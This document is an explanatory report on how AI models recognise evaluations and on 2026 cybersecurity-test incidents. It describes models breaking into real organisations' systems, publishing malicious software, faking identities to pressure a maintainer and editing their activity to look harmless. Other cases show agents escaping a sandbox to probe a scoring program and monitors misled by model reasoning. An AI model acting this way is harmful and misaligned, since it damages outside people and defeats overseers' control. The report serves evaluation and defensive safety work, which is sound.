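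Developers can conveniently dismiss any bad result in the top right-hand box as role-play. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that a model's stated reasons for thinking people were simulated were often invalid. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model calls the setting a simulation. That seems right for safety decisions, since a model that does harm whenever it decides nothing is real could harm real people if it is mistaken.

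### How often models suspect a test

Suspicion of this kind is now common. Anthropic's researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. In 43% of their test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company does not report whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell which way to adjust the other results.

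On 2 December 2026 AISI published AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of models before their release. In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. (It is a coincidence that Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate was also 96%.)

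A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. Souly and colleagues saw models raise the idea of a test, carry on with the task and later reason confidently as if everything were real. The 96% figure therefore doesn't measure how often suspicion changed what Mythos 5.2 did, and such a high rate makes that harder to find out. Lynch and colleagues could compare Claude Opus 4's behaviour in runs where it reached different conclusions about whether the scenario was real. But if a model raises the question in 96 runs out of 100, only four are left for studying what it does when the thought has not occurred to it.

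### Making the tests more realistic

Souly and colleagues distinguish between a model's suspicion of its surroundings and its suspicion of its task. Testers can improve the surroundings by fixing clumsy imitations of a user, implausible files and suspiciously convenient tools. The task is harder to disguise, because a model that must either accept being replaced or endanger a man's marriage has good reason to suspect that the situation was staged.

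To make the simulation more realistic, the researchers copied the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's real coding assistant. They then reran ordinary jobs that their colleagues had given the real assistant and asked models to tell the simulated versions from the originals. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the simulation was used for scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, models could still distinguish these from real work, often citing the high stakes. The researchers found no sabotage in any of the four models they tested. Because the models showed suspicion, the researchers present this as initial evidence, not as proof that the models are safe.

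Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used a model's own judgement to make its tests more realistic. At each step of a test, the AI model running the simulation drafted several versions of what would happen next. A copy of the model under test criticised them and picked the one that looked most like real use. To measure realism, they showed the model a finished test beside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell the difference, it would choose the test half the time.

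| Model under test | Test judged more realistic, before | Test judged more realistic, after | Worrying behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Even the improved tests are far from 50%. Greater realism also changed which faults appeared, as the last column shows. The cruder tests had made GPT-5.5 look too dangerous and Sonnet 4.6 look too safe. In those tests, GPT-5.5 did badly mainly by taking drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and had no one else to tell. The realistic versions applied less pressure and usually included a person it could contact, and it raised its concerns with that person instead. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the crude tests stated the harm openly, but it went along more often when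 the harm was part of routine work and built up gradually.

As the tests became more realistic, however, they drifted away from the behaviour that the researchers had set out to examine. Using the same computing power for longer tests with more attempts, rather than for realism, revealed more bad behaviour, though in less believable settings. A tester who wants to find as many faults as possible would reasonably choose more attempts, while one who suspects that a model is behaving well only because it is being tested needs realistic tests.

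Another method builds tests from real sessions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 recorded sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, cut each one off partway, and had an AI model continue it as the user. The continuation steers towards a small temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file when the agent's own password fails. An AI judge compared some of these sessions with other real ones and chose the continued session as the more realistic 42% of the time. It chose the untouched originals 43% of the time, so the continuation barely reduced realism. It chose tests invented from scratch 29% of the time.

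In 900 of these tests, no model stated that it was being tested, and five raised the possibility. Those figures cover only what the models wrote, and the realism scores come from just ten of the original sessions, but they are far better than the results for dramatic scenarios. The faults Lim and Neo found were also far less dramatic. Depending on the model, the agent misused the colleague's password in 1% to 6% of sessions. One model, Kimi K3, kept getting around locked files after written instructions not to.

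This is useful to anyone who uses a coding agent, but it does not replace the blackmail test. An ordinary session can plausibly continue to a point where the model borrows a password, but one in which it discovers an affair and a plot to replace it would soon look invented again. The most realistic methods therefore work best for studying the mildest faults, and testers who want to study the worst ones still have to accept some suspicion from the model that the scenario is invented.

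Souly and colleagues give one reason to think such tests remain informative. A model that met a real emergency like this at work might suspect a test because of the same dramatic details, so people would need to know how it behaves when it suspects one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models had been told they were in a simulation but were connected to real systems.

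## AI models told that the real internet was a simulation

In four cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But they could reach the real internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about how the test machines were connected. The models treated real systems as part of an exercise, which is the opposite of the public's mistake in the killer drone case, where people took an invented event for a real one. The models could also do damage by acting on their mistake.

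### The exercise and the incidents

All four tests were capture-the-flag challenges, which human security specialists also use for practice. The player gets an invented story, such as a job at a made-up company, and must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The testers don't prescribe a method, because they want to see how capable the player is. For the same reason, Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, though the models kept their safety training.

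On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added a fourth in a longer assessment on 9 September. The prompts in all four incidents stated that the model had no internet access, and none stated which systems it was allowed to attack.

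| Model | What went wrong with the test | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The invented company had almost the same name as a real one | Attacked the real company, copied user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
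| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise referred to PyPI, a real public library of software | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used one security company's login details to enter its database | Time ran out while it was preparing another attempt |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one outside system | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

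Anthropic believes that all 15 systems in the third row belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to clarify that the models had not escaped, because the connection had been open from the start.

### Simulated, or real and fair game

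Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It kept stating that the internet was fake as it tried to get the account it needed to publish the package, and it even searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters.

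Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the website and the name matched. When Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run and asked the model whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. It answered yes 75% of the time when they asked whether it had permission to be there, but when they asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none.

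The internal model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete, sealed copy. It assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets. Much later, it noticed a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

### From a faulty set-up to biased reasoning

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is whether a model reliably acts as people intend. On this view, the models had believed what Anthropic told them, and the newest one had stopped when it learned the truth. That was a sensible first explanation, because these tests often include realistic details and a convincing website may still be simulated.

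A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both its own security and the models. The September assessment faults the models for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets them carry on, and for recklessness, which means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also admits that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what Claude said it believed. Whatever pushed a model towards an attack could also have shaped the reasons it wrote down.

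To check Mythos 5's account, the researchers showed each output it had received to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It had attributed 72% of the outputs to the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% came from a real system.

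That gap doesn't prove bias. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to doubt that what it saw was real. The copies didn't know the model had been told this.

The change over time is harder to excuse. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, it said they might about 88% of the time. That rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero when the model published the package, even though the model had mostly found further signs in the meantime that the internet was real. When it admitted some possibility of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in 7%.

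The most useful evidence comes from replays in which the researchers edited what Mythos 5 had seen, adding signs that the internet was real just before it settled on its plan. The model then noted that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If it had attacked because it falsely believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. Only an explicit statement that a system was live on the public internet made the model drop its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

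The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Mythos 5 referred to the simulation in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these the tools' output suggested that the internet was real. This output can include made-up content, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own.

The replays also undermined the most reassuring part of the July account. When replayed from the point where it had recognised a real company, the internal model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 43% (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the model instead repeated the same reasoning each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

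Anthropic was investigating its own product, but its conclusions became harsher as it went on, which counts in its favour. It has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can check the analysis. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers can use Anthropic's internal systems much as its staff do. METR did not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by the end of October.

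### Incidents at AISI and OpenAI

AISI had its own incident in July 2026, during a similar hacking challenge. It had deliberately given the models internet access to match what a human attacker has. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that models acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

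In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI had intended the models to have internet access, so a false statement about isolation cannot explain what they did.

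Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this attack after adding to the model's summary of its earlier work up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every replay that included all 16 pieces. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

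This looks worse than Anthropic's result, in which one plain sentence always stopped the original plan. The position of the warning may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the last output the model had read, while AISI put its warnings in a summary of past work.

OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of an environment that really was sealed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board and 700 took part in the attack. The apparent aim of the attack was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. In each of Anthropic's incidents, by contrast,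 the models worked alone, and Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide anything.

Such incidents are not inevitable. When METR (2026) first scanned its own tests of AI agents, it found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outsider.

### Repeating the incident in a simulation

Four incidents are too few to show how often a model would do this, so Anthropic built a version with a simulated internet, in which a model could solve the task only by going outside the stated limits. AISI built 100 simulated challenges. The table shows how often four Claude models took at least one severely harmful action in Anthropic's version, and how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in AISI's.

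| Model | Anthropic: severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in both columns. But the rate for Opus 5 is about 30 times higher in Anthropic's test than in AISI's, and the rate for Mythos 5.1 is over 100 times higher. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since Anthropic also counted faking an identity or deceiving someone. Its test also used a program that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Like the blackmail rates, these figures can help identify an unusually bad model, but they don't estimate how any model behaves in real use.

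In every run of Anthropic's replication in which a model did something severely harmful, the model had correctly treated the systems or the people as fake in its reasoning. This points to a more basic limitation of simulated tests. A model that attacks only when it has good evidence that nobody real is there could behave identically in a simulation to one that decides nobody real is there whenever an attack would finish the task, but only the second would be dangerous on the real internet.

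GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the results were fabricated. AISI therefore can't tell how the model would act on a real network. The attacks still went beyond its instructions, whether or not they could have hurt anyone.

Giving both of the imagined models real targets would show the difference between them, but no responsible tester would do that. A safer experiment, which wouldn't require letting a model attack anything, would show models records from real and simulated systems and score how accurately the models tell the two apart. Half the time, the model would also have an unfinished task that it could complete only if the system were fake. If a model was worse at recognizing real systems when it had such a task, that would show bias.

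Low scores can also mislead, partly because newer Claude models more often suspect a test. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in AISI's simulation, but the reasons it gave for holding back were mostly practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. It might therefore behave worse where attacking is easier.

### A habit from training

Mythos 5 may have picked up its habit from other exercises. AI companies train models on huge numbers of practice tasks, many of which use mock websites where nobody can get hurt. In one such task, Mythos 5 had no payment card and decided to use a colleague's because it believed, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. A model that learns to relax its standards in artificial settings may also relax them in real settings that seem artificial. This would be harmful transfer, as when people who learned to go down to the cellar in a zombie drill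 do the same in a flood.

The evidence for this cause is suggestive at best. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts excused this way in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, and these episodes became rarer as training went on.

Anthropic has better evidence for a remedy, which is to train the model on some deliberately impossible tasks that reward it only for accepting that it has failed. Anthropic left its early versions of these tasks out of the training for the released Mythos 5, partly because staff found the model more usable without them, but it now thinks this was a mistake. A comparison version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

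### Limits, exits and stop rules

The design of the tests was also at fault. Exercises for people have long had rules for keeping fiction and reality apart. Before security specialists attack a client's systems, the two sides normally agree in writing which systems they may attack, which methods they may not use and whom to call if something goes wrong. Soldiers on exercise often begin radio messages with "exercise", and British forces say "no duff" to mark a real emergency. In American military flying, any pilot can halt a practice fight by calling "knock it off".

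The prompts in the Claude tests described the models as having no internet access, which was false. A model that then found a working website had to doubt either the prompt or the website. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction still applies if the isolation fails, so a model that finds an open connection has already been told not to use it.

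Stated limits would have mattered most for Opus 4.7, which had already identified its target as real. In replays, the model touched the company's site about 69% of the time, and 67% when a record was added showing that the company had existed for years. A notice on the site that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and a note from the person running the test cut it to zero.

Limits also seem to have less effect as a model gets further into a task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before a harmful step, but in 40% when they reminded it three turns earlier. Its run in the incident lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so one sentence at the top of the prompt would probably not have been enough. Testers may need to repeat the limits throughout a run.

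The invented company also shared its name with a real one, and an invented document led the model to a real software library. Anthropic is not sure whether publishing a package there was the solution the designers had in mind. Testers can avoid some of this overlap with the real world by checking every invented name against real websites beforehand. They could also agree on a signal that means "this is real" and promise in the prompt never to use it as part of the story. Without that promise, a model in a convincing simulation can dismiss any warning as part of the story.

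Two models had no legitimate way to succeed because their targets were gone, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly led models to believe that no solution existed within the limits. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command failed. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a working way to quit and an assurance that quitting had no penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Providing a working exit takes little effort, as does following Anthropic's new rule that testers should first confirm that a challenge is solvable.

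Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after reading an instruction not to, so someone else must be able to stop the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had added live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

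A monitor should not rely on the participant's own account of what is real. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, an AI model that reviews records afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it read Mythos 5's reasoning and accepted that everything was simulated. When it could not see the reasoning, it flagged about half. But hiding the reasoning would not work in every case, because the same monitor would have caught the internal model only through that model's written remarks about the harm it had caused. Testers could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and stop the test if either version flags a problem.

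Isolating a test from the internet makes it less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a model that can't download ordinary tools may look less capable than it is. Telling the model its limits reduces realism far less and makes the results easier to interpret. A model that attacks an outsider after reading that outsiders are off limits has disobeyed, whereas one that was given no limits may have misunderstood the exercise.
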